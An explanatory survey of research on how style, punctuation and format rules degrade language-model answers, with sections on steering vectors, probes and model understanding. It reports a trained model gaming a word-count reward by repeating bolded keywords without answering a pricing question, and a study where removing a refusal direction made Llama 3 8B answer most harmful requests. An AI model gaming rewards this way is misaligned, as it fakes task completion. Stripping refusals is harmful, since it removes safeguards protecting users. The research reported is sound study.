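*One Token Away from Collapse*, from April 2026, measured this kind of loss. The researchers wrote 40 questions that call for a full answer, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview. Seven models answered each question as written and again with one of eight bans added. Six of the bans covered commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", and linking words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or lists.

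GPT-4o then read the two answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, meaning how thoroughly it covered the topic. The loss is

loss = (rating without the ban − rating with the ban) / rating without the ban

For example, Qwen2.5-7B's average rating fell from 8.97 to 4.66, a loss of 48.1%. That was the largest average loss, and Mistral 7B had the smallest, at 17.4%. These are the losses for four of the models:

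| Ban | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 23.5% | 31.0% | 42.1% | 71.0% |
| Semicolons | 12.8% | 25.6% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| The word "the" | 20.4% | 24.2% | 32.0% | 50.7% |
| Lists | 2.8% | 16.8% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Average of all eight | 17.4% | 25.9% | 31.0% | 48.1% |

The semicolon result is the most surprising. Writing without commas or "the" is awkward, but hardly any explanation needs a semicolon, so the rule's difficulty can't account for a loss of a quarter or more. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did no better, losing 34.7%.

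The researchers also gave two of the small models rules a company might really use. When told to use a professional tone, Llama 3.1 8B lost 12.6% and Qwen2.5-7B lost 20.2%. When openers such as "Certainly!" were banned, they lost 17.6% and 40.4%, and Qwen's average answer shrank from 448 words to 113. A rule to use plain language led to even larger losses, but some of that loss is what the user asked for, because a simple explanation has to leave out technical detail.

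### Worse or only shorter?

A shorter answer can be better, so the researchers checked whether the restricted answers had lost content. For eight questions and three models, they had GPT-4o list the separate factual claims in each unrestricted answer and look for them in the restricted one. It found only 49.8% of the claims there.

When Mistral 7B had to avoid lists, its answers were slightly longer and GPT-4o rated them almost as highly, but they contained only 59% of the original claims. That figure probably overstates the damage, because two good answers to the same question will often include different facts. Comparing two unrestricted answers would show how many claims differ even without a ban on lists.

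The human evaluation is better evidence. Ten people with graduate-level training in science or engineering rated 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer had followed a rule. Their ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 17.4% for Mistral, 27.0% for Llama and 46.9% for Qwen, close to GPT-4o's figures. Ratings for correctness fell less, by 6.0%, 11.2% and 21.8%. The evaluators did not even find the restricted answers more concise, although their instructions said that a short answer with little content doesn't count as concise.

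### Planning or inability?

A model might write less under a ban because it can't express the same content within the rule, or because it settles on a brief kind of answer before it starts, even though it could express the same content. The researchers call the second possibility a planning failure and offer three pieces of evidence for it.

The researchers first gave the same bans to base models, which have had no instruction tuning. On average, the bans made little difference. If a full explanation required commas, the base models' answers should have gotten worse too, so the researchers concluded that instruction tuning causes the problem. It seems to teach models a few successful templates, such as a bold title followed by numbered points, and a model that can't use its template writes a short paragraph instead.

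Some results differ from the averages. Banning "the" reduced the quality of answers from the base versions of Llama and Mistral by 23% and 24%, about as much as it did for the tuned versions. Base models also wrote worse answers to begin with, so their quality had less room to fall.

Next, the researchers tested whether they could predict an answer's length before the model had written a word. They recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, at the end of each prompt. They then fitted a simple formula, known as a linear probe, that predicts length from those numbers. They scored its predictions on prompts it had not seen:

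R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe / squared error of always guessing the average length)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The scores for five tuned models ran from 0.51 to 0.94. The scores for the base versions of Llama and Qwen were negative, so the probe did worse than guessing the average.

This result is weaker than it looks because only some of the prompts contained a ban. If a model writes much less under a ban, a probe could predict the length of its answers well just by detecting the ban. Such a probe would also do best for the models with the largest losses, which is the pattern the researchers found. The probes show that the model has the information needed to set a short length before it starts writing, but not that the length is already set.

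The most persuasive test let the model write freely and then asked it to rewrite its answer under the ban. The researchers tried this with ten questions and the bans on commas and "the". These are the results beside those for the base models and the probes:

| Model | Loss, base version | Loss, tuned version | Probe R² | Length kept, one step | Length kept, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 17% | 0.51 | 52% | 91% |
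| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 26% | 0.75 | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% gain | 48% | 0.93 | 13% | 59% |

When asked how vaccines work, Qwen normally wrote 402 words in seven numbered steps. If the prompt also banned the word "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words. But when it rewrote its long answer without "the", it kept all seven steps and used 323 words, so the 55-word answer was evidently not short because Qwen couldn't write a longer one under the rule.

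In one case, part of the loss comes from the model's inability to write a full answer under the rule. Without commas, Qwen kept 9% of its usual length when it answered in one step, and still only 40% when it answered first and then rewrote the answer to remove them. The two-step test also measured length rather than quality, and the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive, which the one-step prompt did not. A user who wants a full answer without commas might therefore get a fuller one just by asking for a full answer, though the evidence so far is for rewriting.

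### A loss that single scores miss

Most benchmarks have a judge score each answer by itself. When GPT-4o mini judged Llama 3.1 8B's answers this way, the bans appeared to lower quality by only 3.5%. When it compared each restricted answer with the unrestricted one, the drop was 23.4%. For the ban on lists, single scoring showed no loss, while paired comparison showed a loss of 12.9%.

The researchers' explanation is that a short answer can be accurate and clear in every sentence, so the judge has no sign of what is missing. That is plausible, but the two methods also measured different things, since the single scores averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, while the paired figure covers only comprehensiveness. The paired prompt also instructed the judge to "be discriminating" and use the full scale, which would widen any gap. The human evaluators saw the answers in pairs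 too, so their ratings don't settle which figure is closer to the truth. Still, anyone testing a new style rule should compare answers with and without it, because a score for the restricted answer alone might not reveal a large loss.

The seven models are all small or old by the standards of December 2026, and the only commercial one is GPT-4o mini, from 2024. The results may not hold for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Studies of other kinds of rules have tested somewhat newer models.

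### Rules that the model was already following

A long explanation has no single right answer, but a maths problem does, which makes any damage easier to measure. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, from January 2026, tested 21 models on maths, programming, and questions that require combining facts from several sources. The researchers kept only the tasks that a model had solved. They then described features of its own successful answer, such as its length, tone and method, and added five of these to the request as constraints. The model was thus being told to do what it had just done. The measure, SustainScore, is

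SustainScore = tasks solved with the added constraints / tasks solved without them

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 91.4%, so it failed about one in twelve of the tasks it had previously solved. GPT-4.1 mini scored 76.3% overall and only 50.8% on programming, despite scoring 90.9% on IFEval. Among the small and medium-sized models, the average score was 82.3% with one style constraint and 77.2% with one length constraint.

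In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many crabs three people had in total. Added constraints required at least 18 sentences, clear headings and no use of the word "metal". The model correctly worked out that the three had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. Its answer included a section headed "Verification of Our Answer", which checked the three numbers but not the sum.

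Some of the programming failures look more like conflicts between instructions than lapses in reasoning. One task specified the name of a function, and an added constraint required function or variable names to include "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash put the word in the function's name, so its otherwise correct program failed.

A control experiment suggests that the scores also exaggerate the effect. The researchers padded the original maths problems to the same length as the constrained ones without changing their meaning. Six models failed an average of 5.4% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 10.6% when the extra text consisted of constraints. The first loss, which the researchers call negligible, is about half of the second. Because the test includes only problems that a model got right the first time, any change to the prompt can turn some lucky successes into failures. The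 constraints seem to cause harm, but less than a comparison with 100% implies.

The researchers also measured how much weight models gave the constraints as they wrote, using the attention scores that determine which earlier words influence the next one. In failed answers to maths problems, more of the attention went to the constraints, particularly near the end. The constraints may have drawn attention away from the problem, or the models may have attended more to the constraints after their answers had already started to go wrong.

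### The cost of JSON and other formats

Developers often require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which labels each piece of information so that other software can read it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured what this costs:

format tax = score with free writing − score in the required format

In one study, ten models answered competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. When the prompt asked for a format, the six open models' scores fell by between 0.9 and 6.6 percentage points on average. Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. An older closed model, GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2.

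Software can also force a model to produce a valid format by blocking any symbol that would break it. This blocking lowered the open models' accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the request itself, although many researchers had blamed the blocking for the loss. But GPT-5.4 nano, one of the resistant models, scored 59.4 points lower in maths when software forced it to write XML, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

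Writing quality also fell. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for LaTeX, a format for typesetting documents, a model judge's rating of its prose fell by 13.7 points from 51.5. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging recovered only a little of this, so the prose itself had got worse. Writing freely and converting the text afterwards cut the loss to 6.1 points. The same two steps recovered most of the lost accuracy on the reasoning tasks, just as rewriting restored most of the length of answers without commas. Letting the model reason before answering also helped with reasoning tasks but not with prose.

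An elaborate format can also lower the accuracy of closed models. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked for JSON with separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of that step. On 100 hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Most of the drop was due to the length limit, which cut off nearly half of the answers. With a limit four times higher, accuracy was 84.0%. A simpler JSON format with one field for reasoning didn't lower accuracy, which helps explain why Haiku's accuracy didn't fall in the other study.

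GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and none of its answers hit the length limit, so lack of space did not cause the drop. Fan suggests that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, so accuracy drops only when the task is near the limit of what the model can do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, though that is a difference of seven problems out of 133 and could be chance.

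Sonnet's result is less certain than it seems. When Fan later repeated a test with the elaborate format, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions barely changed. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider ran the model. That may be right, but the format itself could also have been the cause.

Other researchers doubt that formats have much effect. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of the format. According to Fan, they found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. The results are compatible if most of those scenarios were easy for the models, and Fan also found little effect on primary-school maths.

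Overall, newer closed models lose little when they have to answer in an ordinary format. GPT-4o mini, which lost so much under the comma ban, belongs to an older generation that also has trouble with JSON, so current models may handle bans on words and punctuation better too. But a model that handles JSON well may have been trained heavily on JSON in particular, since developers have strong commercial reasons to do that.

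### When the rule wins

The models in these studies did worse at the task when they also tried to obey a style rule. Training can also teach a model to put the rule first. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A usable recipe has to repeat words like "the" and "add", so the model must either break the rule or write a worse recipe. Many models favour the recipe, but those trained with verifiable rewards for obeying rules tend to favour the rule.

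In an extreme case, a trained model was asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, in an answer of at least 972 words with several keywords and some highlighted text. The model wrote "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold over and over, and never mentioned flowers. Each repetition brought it closer to the word count, and the reward did not depend on its answer to the pricing question.

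The training also made answers to ordinary requests worse. Tülu 3 8B's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a model judge compares answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Its maths and general-knowledge scores fell by only one or two points, so it had lost little knowledge and was mainly giving less satisfying answers.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a second opinion to the reward. If an answer earned points for obeying the rules, a reward model also scored its general quality. A score above 7 added 1 to the reward, and a lower score subtracted 0.5. These are the results:

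| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval (familiar rules) | IFBench (new rules) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for obeying rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for rules and quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward restored most of the lost quality, but the model improved by only 4.5 points on new rules instead of 19.1. The two training runs also differed in other settings, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that training a model to follow rules can make its answers worse in other ways, and a benchmark that checks only the rules would rank the version with the 19.1-point gain first.

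### What OpenAI says should happen

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 revision puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also explains how to resolve conflicts between instructions and how to use earlier conversations as evidence of what someone wants. In the same revision, OpenAI removed much of the Spec's detailed guidance on style.

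By this standard, a 55-word answer about vaccines is a failure even though it avoids "the", because someone who bans a word still wants the explanation. The flower shop answer is a worse failure. But putting intent first sometimes means putting the rule ahead of the task. A person who bans commas may be pasting the text into software that starts a new column at each comma, and a single comma would then spoil an otherwise excellent answer. With the tiramisu recipe, the user might be playing a word game or might not have noticed the conflict. A model that can't tell which could point out the problem, or write the recipe with as few repeated words as possible and say so.

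Guidance would help most in cases like these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. He also considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the emphasis on intent may not change much by itself.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the revised Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Training a model to follow a user's intent is harder than training it to follow rules because a program that counts commas can't determine why the user wanted to avoid them.

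## What happens inside a model that is applying a style instruction?

Benchmarks score the text a model writes, but researchers with a copy of the model can also examine the calculations that produce it. Before choosing each word, a model passes the text so far through a series of layers, often about 30. For every word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as its input. A request for formal writing can affect the output only by changing some of these numbers.

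To find the change, researchers run the model on the same request with and without the instruction, and subtract one list of activations from the other. The difference partly reflects that particular request, so they repeat this for many requests and average the results. The average is a steering vector. They can then give the model a new request that doesn't mention style, and add the vector to its activations as it writes:

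new activations = old activations + c × average of (activations with the instruction − activations without it)

The number c sets the strength. Here is an invented example for formality, with two activations instead of several thousand:

| Request | Without "write formally" | With "write formally" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email about the figures | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.9, 2.5) | (0.9, 0.5) |
| Party invitation | (3.0, 1.0) | (3.7, 1.7) | (0.7, 0.7) |

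The average difference is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the next request is for a note to a neighbour, and the activations are (2.0, 1.0). A strength of 2 means adding twice this vector, which changes the activations to (3.6, 2.2), and the model continues its computation with those values. If the vector captures formality, the note will be formal even though nobody asked for that. A strength of −2 should make it more casual. But averaging keeps anything that usually accompanies formality. Models' formal rewrites are often harder to read, so the vector may make the note harder to read too.

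### Styles as directions

Adding a vector to a model's activations moves them in one direction. If this reliably produces a style, then the style corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the model's activations. Researchers were already steering older kinds of neural network with vectors in 2018, and by 2024 they had changed the sentiment, style and language of chat models' answers this way.

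In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (March 2026), Xu and Sheng tested eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. They found a direction for each style by comparing activations on 10,000 requests with and without a system prompt describing it. They then permanently changed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to amplify whatever its layers produced in that direction, instead of adding a vector during each run.

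At the best editing strength for each style, GPT-4o judged that 95% of the edited Llama 3 8B's answers had the right style. An ordinary system prompt achieved 99%, although the paper's text says that editing was more reliable. For a mixture of pessimistic and poetic, editing achieved 95% and a system prompt 75%. GPT-4o was a lenient judge, because it was told to reject an answer only if it clearly lacked the style.

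Xu and Sheng also edited 14 models with between 1.8 and 70 billion parameters. The edits did little damage to answer quality, typically lowering ratings by less than half a point out of 10, but these ratings don't separately measure how well each model adopted the styles.

Some requests were too specific for a single direction. When Xu and Sheng tried to create the persona of a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids, the answers were inconsistent and showed less expertise than a prompt could elicit. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar limit. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering vectors scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting. For imitating public figures, they scored only 51.4, compared with 89.1 for prompting. A direction can apparently supply a general attitude, but sounding like a particular person also requires knowledge about them.

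### When the vector is too strong

Adjusting the strength c seems to offer the fine control that users lack when they want a "slightly friendlier" tone, but it works only within a limited range. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered prose between calm and stormy registers for a project based on Joseph Conrad's sea story. It tested vectors between 5% and 50% of the typical size of the activations, at each of 28 layers. Fairly strong vectors in the middle layers gave the most control, but the text became less coherent as the strength rose. Turning calm prose stormy was easier than the reverse.

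Making a steering vector too strong can weaken the requested quality. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, traits were most evident at moderate strengths and faded at higher ones, as the answers became less coherent and relevant. One likely reason is that adding a large vector produces activations unlike any the later layers processed in training.

The breakdown also depends on the direction of steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B's text broke down sooner when a vector pushed it towards an extreme persona than towards neutral writing. Tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict this breakdown. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), however, found that the least coherent answers from steered Llama models were correct only 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent. The two findings are compatible because the correlation between coherence and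 accuracy in individual answers was only about 0.3.

### Steering towards a rule

The same method can make models obey hard constraints. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) made vectors for IFEval's format rules and tested them on four small models. They chose each vector's strength so that it moved the activations to their average position for prompts containing the instruction.

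Without an instruction or a vector, the models met the format rules about 10% of the time by accident. A vector alone raised this to about 30%. When the prompt contained the instruction, the models complied between 60% and 90% of the time, and adding the vector clearly helped two of the four. A vector for brevity gave finer control. As its strength rose from 0 to 40, a film plot shrank from 324 words to a single sentence of 23. In a few cases, adding a vector made a model repeat itself or write nonsense.

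Adding the vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues instead subtracted the vector for including it. The first approach may have failed because the activations at the end of the prompt encode the word itself more clearly than whether to use it.

Vectors from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 also worked in the base models. In the smaller base model, they worked better than its own vectors. This fits the evidence that instruction tuning mostly draws on knowledge the base model already has.

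A larger test from October 2026, *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), asks whether a direction learned from prompts with an instruction can produce the same behaviour without it. It uses 1,014 questions to find the directions and another 1,014 to test them. The five constraints are to write in lowercase, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" These are the average shares of successful answers:

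| Model | No instruction or steering | Best steering method | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

Steering worked better for lowercase than for most other rules. On the rule that required a fixed closing sentence, every steering method failed every time on all three models. Stolfo and colleagues attributed their own trouble with endings to averaging over prompts that asked for different sentences. That can't explain the failure here, because the sentence was always the same. More likely, the methods failed because they steer about equally strongly at every word, while a closing sentence has to appear once, in the right place. Tone, like lowercase, applies to the whole answer, so the failure on endings may not mean that steering vectors are bad at tone.

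### Sparse features

A steering vector may combine several things, which researchers can try to separate with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a list of tens of thousands. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of French.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, used sparse autoencoders to study instructions to translate, summarise or include a keyword. They worded each instruction in six ways, in several languages, and looked for features that consistently became active when the instruction was present. For translation into French, one such feature responded to the names of languages and to words such as "to" and "from".

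Adding that feature alone never made the model translate. Adding fewer than five features had almost no effect, and adding 15 worked best. With 15, about a quarter of the answers followed the instruction fully, and about 70% counted as at least a partial success. Both figures were lower with 30 features. The standard for partial success was very loose; for example, one answer that met it announced a French translation and then continued in garbled English.

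Steering worked best in the last layer. Moving it one layer earlier cut the looser score from 64% to 33%. After the last layer, the model only has to choose the next word, so the features may work mainly by making French words more likely, without starting the model's usual translation process. He and colleagues did not test tone, but their results suggest that even a simple instruction involves more than one recognisable feature.

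### Predicting a broken rule

The probes that predicted answer length showed that activations can contain information about an answer before the model starts writing it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, used similar probes to predict whether a model would obey its instruction. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where chance is 50%.

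The probes ranked the pair correctly 74% to 88% of the time when familiar kinds of instruction were attached to new tasks, but did little better than chance on kinds of instruction absent from their training. The models therefore don't seem to have one general signal that they are about to break a rule, or at least these probes did not find one. Moving the activations along the direction linked to success improved compliance, but the direction had more to do with how the prompt was worded than with how hard the task or the instruction was. A warning based on it might therefore detect awkward phrasing but miss a clear instruction that is hard to follow.

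Later results are also mixed. A companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that internal states improved estimates of whether a model had followed an instruction, but were still inadequate in complex cases. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted task success rather than obedience to rules, and its predictions got worse when models reasoned at length. That makes sense because the outcome then depends more on text the model hasn't written yet.

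*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tried to predict whether a model's recipes would avoid each of five ingredients. Always guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt beat that baseline only for soy sauce and sugar, while asking the model about its ingredients beat it for four of the five. The model could evidently work out information that the probes could not read, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

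### Does the model use these directions itself?

If adding a vector to a model's activations makes a note formal, the model can respond to movement in that direction, but the instruction "write formally" may normally work some other way. The vector comes from prompts containing the instruction, so the instruction does move the activations in that direction on average. That movement could still be a by-product of whatever produces the formal writing.

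*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats prompts and steering vectors as two ways to change, roughly, how strongly the model expects a concept to apply. It also acknowledges that nobody knows exactly why steering works.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared how instructions and steering change a model's activations. They took answers that a model had written under an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and ran the same text through the model with and without that instruction. Subtracting one set of activations from the other showed that the instruction changed them greatly at some words and barely at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength at every word.

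Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a steering method to set a different strength for each word. It outperformed earlier methods and compared well with prompting on two of three benchmarks, but not on IFEval. A direction with varying strength may therefore approximate fairly well how a prompt changes a model's attitude, but they say that their assumptions do not hold for every instruction.

Instructions for short tasks also have effects at different layers that can combine to more than their sum. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) instructed OLMo 2 models to do tasks such as stating the opposite of an adjective. They copied the activations from the end of the instruction into a run that contained only the adjective. Copying them at two layers together helped the model find the answer more than the two layers' separate effects added together.

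A linear probe could still identify the task from those activations more than 98% of the time, so an instruction can be easy to read from the activations even when its effect is not a simple addition. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the early layers form a summary of the instruction, which selects the parts of the later layers that handle the task. Their tasks had one-word answers, so instructions about tone may work differently.

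Removing a direction is a stronger test than adding one. Xu and Sheng removed a refusal direction, which they found from the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. The share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered unsafely then rose from 5% to 84%, which is good evidence that the model's refusals normally depend on that direction.

Researchers could remove the formality direction from a model and then ask it for a formal email. If the model still wrote one, it must have another way to follow the instruction. If it failed but could still write sad or poetic text on request, the direction would probably be part of how it normally writes formally. The test requires access to the weights, so only the companies that made GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 could run it on those models.

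## Does following style instructions show understanding?

Suppose a user asks a model to make this email less passive-aggressive but keep the complaint: "Thanks so much for getting to this whenever it suits you! It's only the second time I've asked for the figures, and the report isn't due until Thursday, so please don't rush." A good rewrite might be: "This is the second time I've asked for the figures. The report is due on Thursday, so please send them soon."

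The rewrite contains fewer polite phrases than the original. A model that softened every email by adding thanks and reassurance would make this one worse, because the thanks and reassurance already in it are sarcastic. The model has to remove them and keep the fact that this is a second request, although the instruction doesn't tell it to do either.

### The argument for understanding

Someone who thinks that success at this task shows understanding could argue as follows:

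1. The instruction doesn't name any words to add, remove or replace.
2. The right changes differ from one email to the next, so no fixed list of substitutions would work for all of them.
3. A model that reliably makes the right changes to new emails must therefore respond to both their tone and their content, and treat the two differently.
4. Responding correctly to tone and content in new cases is at least part of understanding the instruction.
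5. Models do reliably make the right changes to new emails.

If all five premises are true, models understand at least part of the instruction. The fifth is an empirical claim, and the studies of over-editing already cast some doubt on it. Critics mostly dispute the third and fourth.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) defend a claim close to the third premise. They gave models written descriptions, without examples, of invented languages with rules that are rare or unknown in real ones. The correct answers look unlike ordinary text, so a model that only reproduced common sequences of words should usually get them wrong. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model and a Qwen model with and without reasoning, running each 50 times on each rule. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models.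 Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions from the meaning of an instruction, but say this is not evidence of human-equivalent understanding. They also suggest that a model may grasp an instruction and still drift towards text that merely looks plausible, which would fit models' tendency to slip back into their default style. These are early results from a larger project, and none of the rules concerned tone.

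Others argue that understanding can be partial. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas, but not with the kind that depends on having a body and lasting experience. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's failure at a task people find easy doesn't prove that it lacks the ability altogether. On these views, a model could understand the instruction "less passive-aggressive" well enough to edit an email without knowing what it's like to receive a passive-aggressive one.

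### The argument against

The best-known general argument against understanding is Bender and Koller's (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* argues that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. It defines meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what its speaker intends to communicate. Text doesn't contain those intentions, so a system that learns only to predict text has nothing to connect the words to. On this view, such a system would not understand the instruction, however well it rewrote the email.

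Strictly, the argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. Chat models also learn from people's rankings of their answers, and those rankings depend partly on what the people wanted. A defender could reply that a ranking adds a number to the text but still leaves out the intention. Either way, the argument is about what counts as understanding, so it doesn't predict which emails a model will rewrite badly.

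A more specific objection can be tested. Passive-aggressive office emails are a common subject, so a model may have learned from its training data what rewrites of them usually look like. It may then produce a typical rewrite without responding to this particular complaint. If so, the third premise is false, and the model should do well with emails about late figures but worse with passive-aggressive museum labels.

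The objection that a model is merely mimicking a style is useful only if the critic names something that an imitator would get wrong. Without such a test, a critic can make the objection to any performance, however good. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* compares the charge of "mere mimicry" with Thomas Jefferson's dismissal of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet, as a talented imitator.

### Do models use the meaning of an instruction?

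One way to test whether a model uses an instruction's meaning is to replace the instruction with a bad one. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) compared more than 30 handwritten prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described the task properly, while others were irrelevant or misleading. Models trained on a few examples often learned just as fast with the bad prompts as with the good ones, even models with up to 175 billion parameters. Webson and Pavlick found that the choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", had more effect than the meaning of the rest of the prompt.

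Models that were given examples could work out the task from them, so they didn't need the instruction. The results were more mixed for instruction-tuned models that received no examples. *Can Large Language Models Truly Follow your Instructions?*, another early study, reversed the instructions in nine benchmarks. On the reversed versions, larger models did worse than smaller ones, and all of the models, including InstructGPT, did far worse than people.

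In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption, made in studies like Webson and Pavlick's, that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. They found that people, like the models, ignored irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task well. But when the instructions were misleading, people followed them and the models did not. So only Webson and Pavlick's results for misleading prompts show a difference between the models and people.

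Current models are very different in this respect. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, on computers and on a simulated robot. Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting point but different rules, such as which letter case to use when rewriting a notification. An agent that relied on habit could satisfy at most one version. On a set of 37 computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model slightly older than GPT-6.2, completed 67.6% when given the written rule and 5.4% when given only the goal, so it was clearly using the content of the rule.

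GPT-6 Astra was less consistent across the three versions. When it had to learn the rule from a video, it completed 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the tasks under the three rules, and 37.8% of the tasks under every rule. The last figure could not have been higher than 48.6%, the completion rate under each of the two harder rules, so most of the apparent inconsistency comes from the difficulty of those rules. Still, a test with only the easiest rule would have made the model look twice as reliable.

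### Stating a rule and applying it

A model can use an instruction and still have a poor grasp of the concepts in it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues looked for models that could explain a concept but not apply it. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme but fills in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

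Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept could answer them all correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. An exam designed for people would then be a poor test for that model.

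The team used definitions as keystones. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise examples of the concepts, write their own, and edit texts so that they did or didn't qualify. These are the average shares of wrong answers about concepts that the models had defined correctly:

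| Concepts | Recognising | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

A model's ability to define a concept evidently did not reliably predict its ability to use it. But some of these errors may have had other causes. For literary techniques, each writing task added a theme, a required word and a rule of form, such as using no adjectives, so a model could understand paradox and still fail because it used an adjective. Error rates were highest for writing game-theory examples, which had to contain specified numbers that a program checked.

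In the task closest to a tone edit, the models had to add a line of dialogue to a Reddit post so that the writer clearly did, or clearly did not, show a psychological bias such as catastrophising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in 11 attempts, Gemini 2.0 Flash made one, and GPT-4o made four. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the gap between defining a concept and using it depends heavily on the concept and the model.

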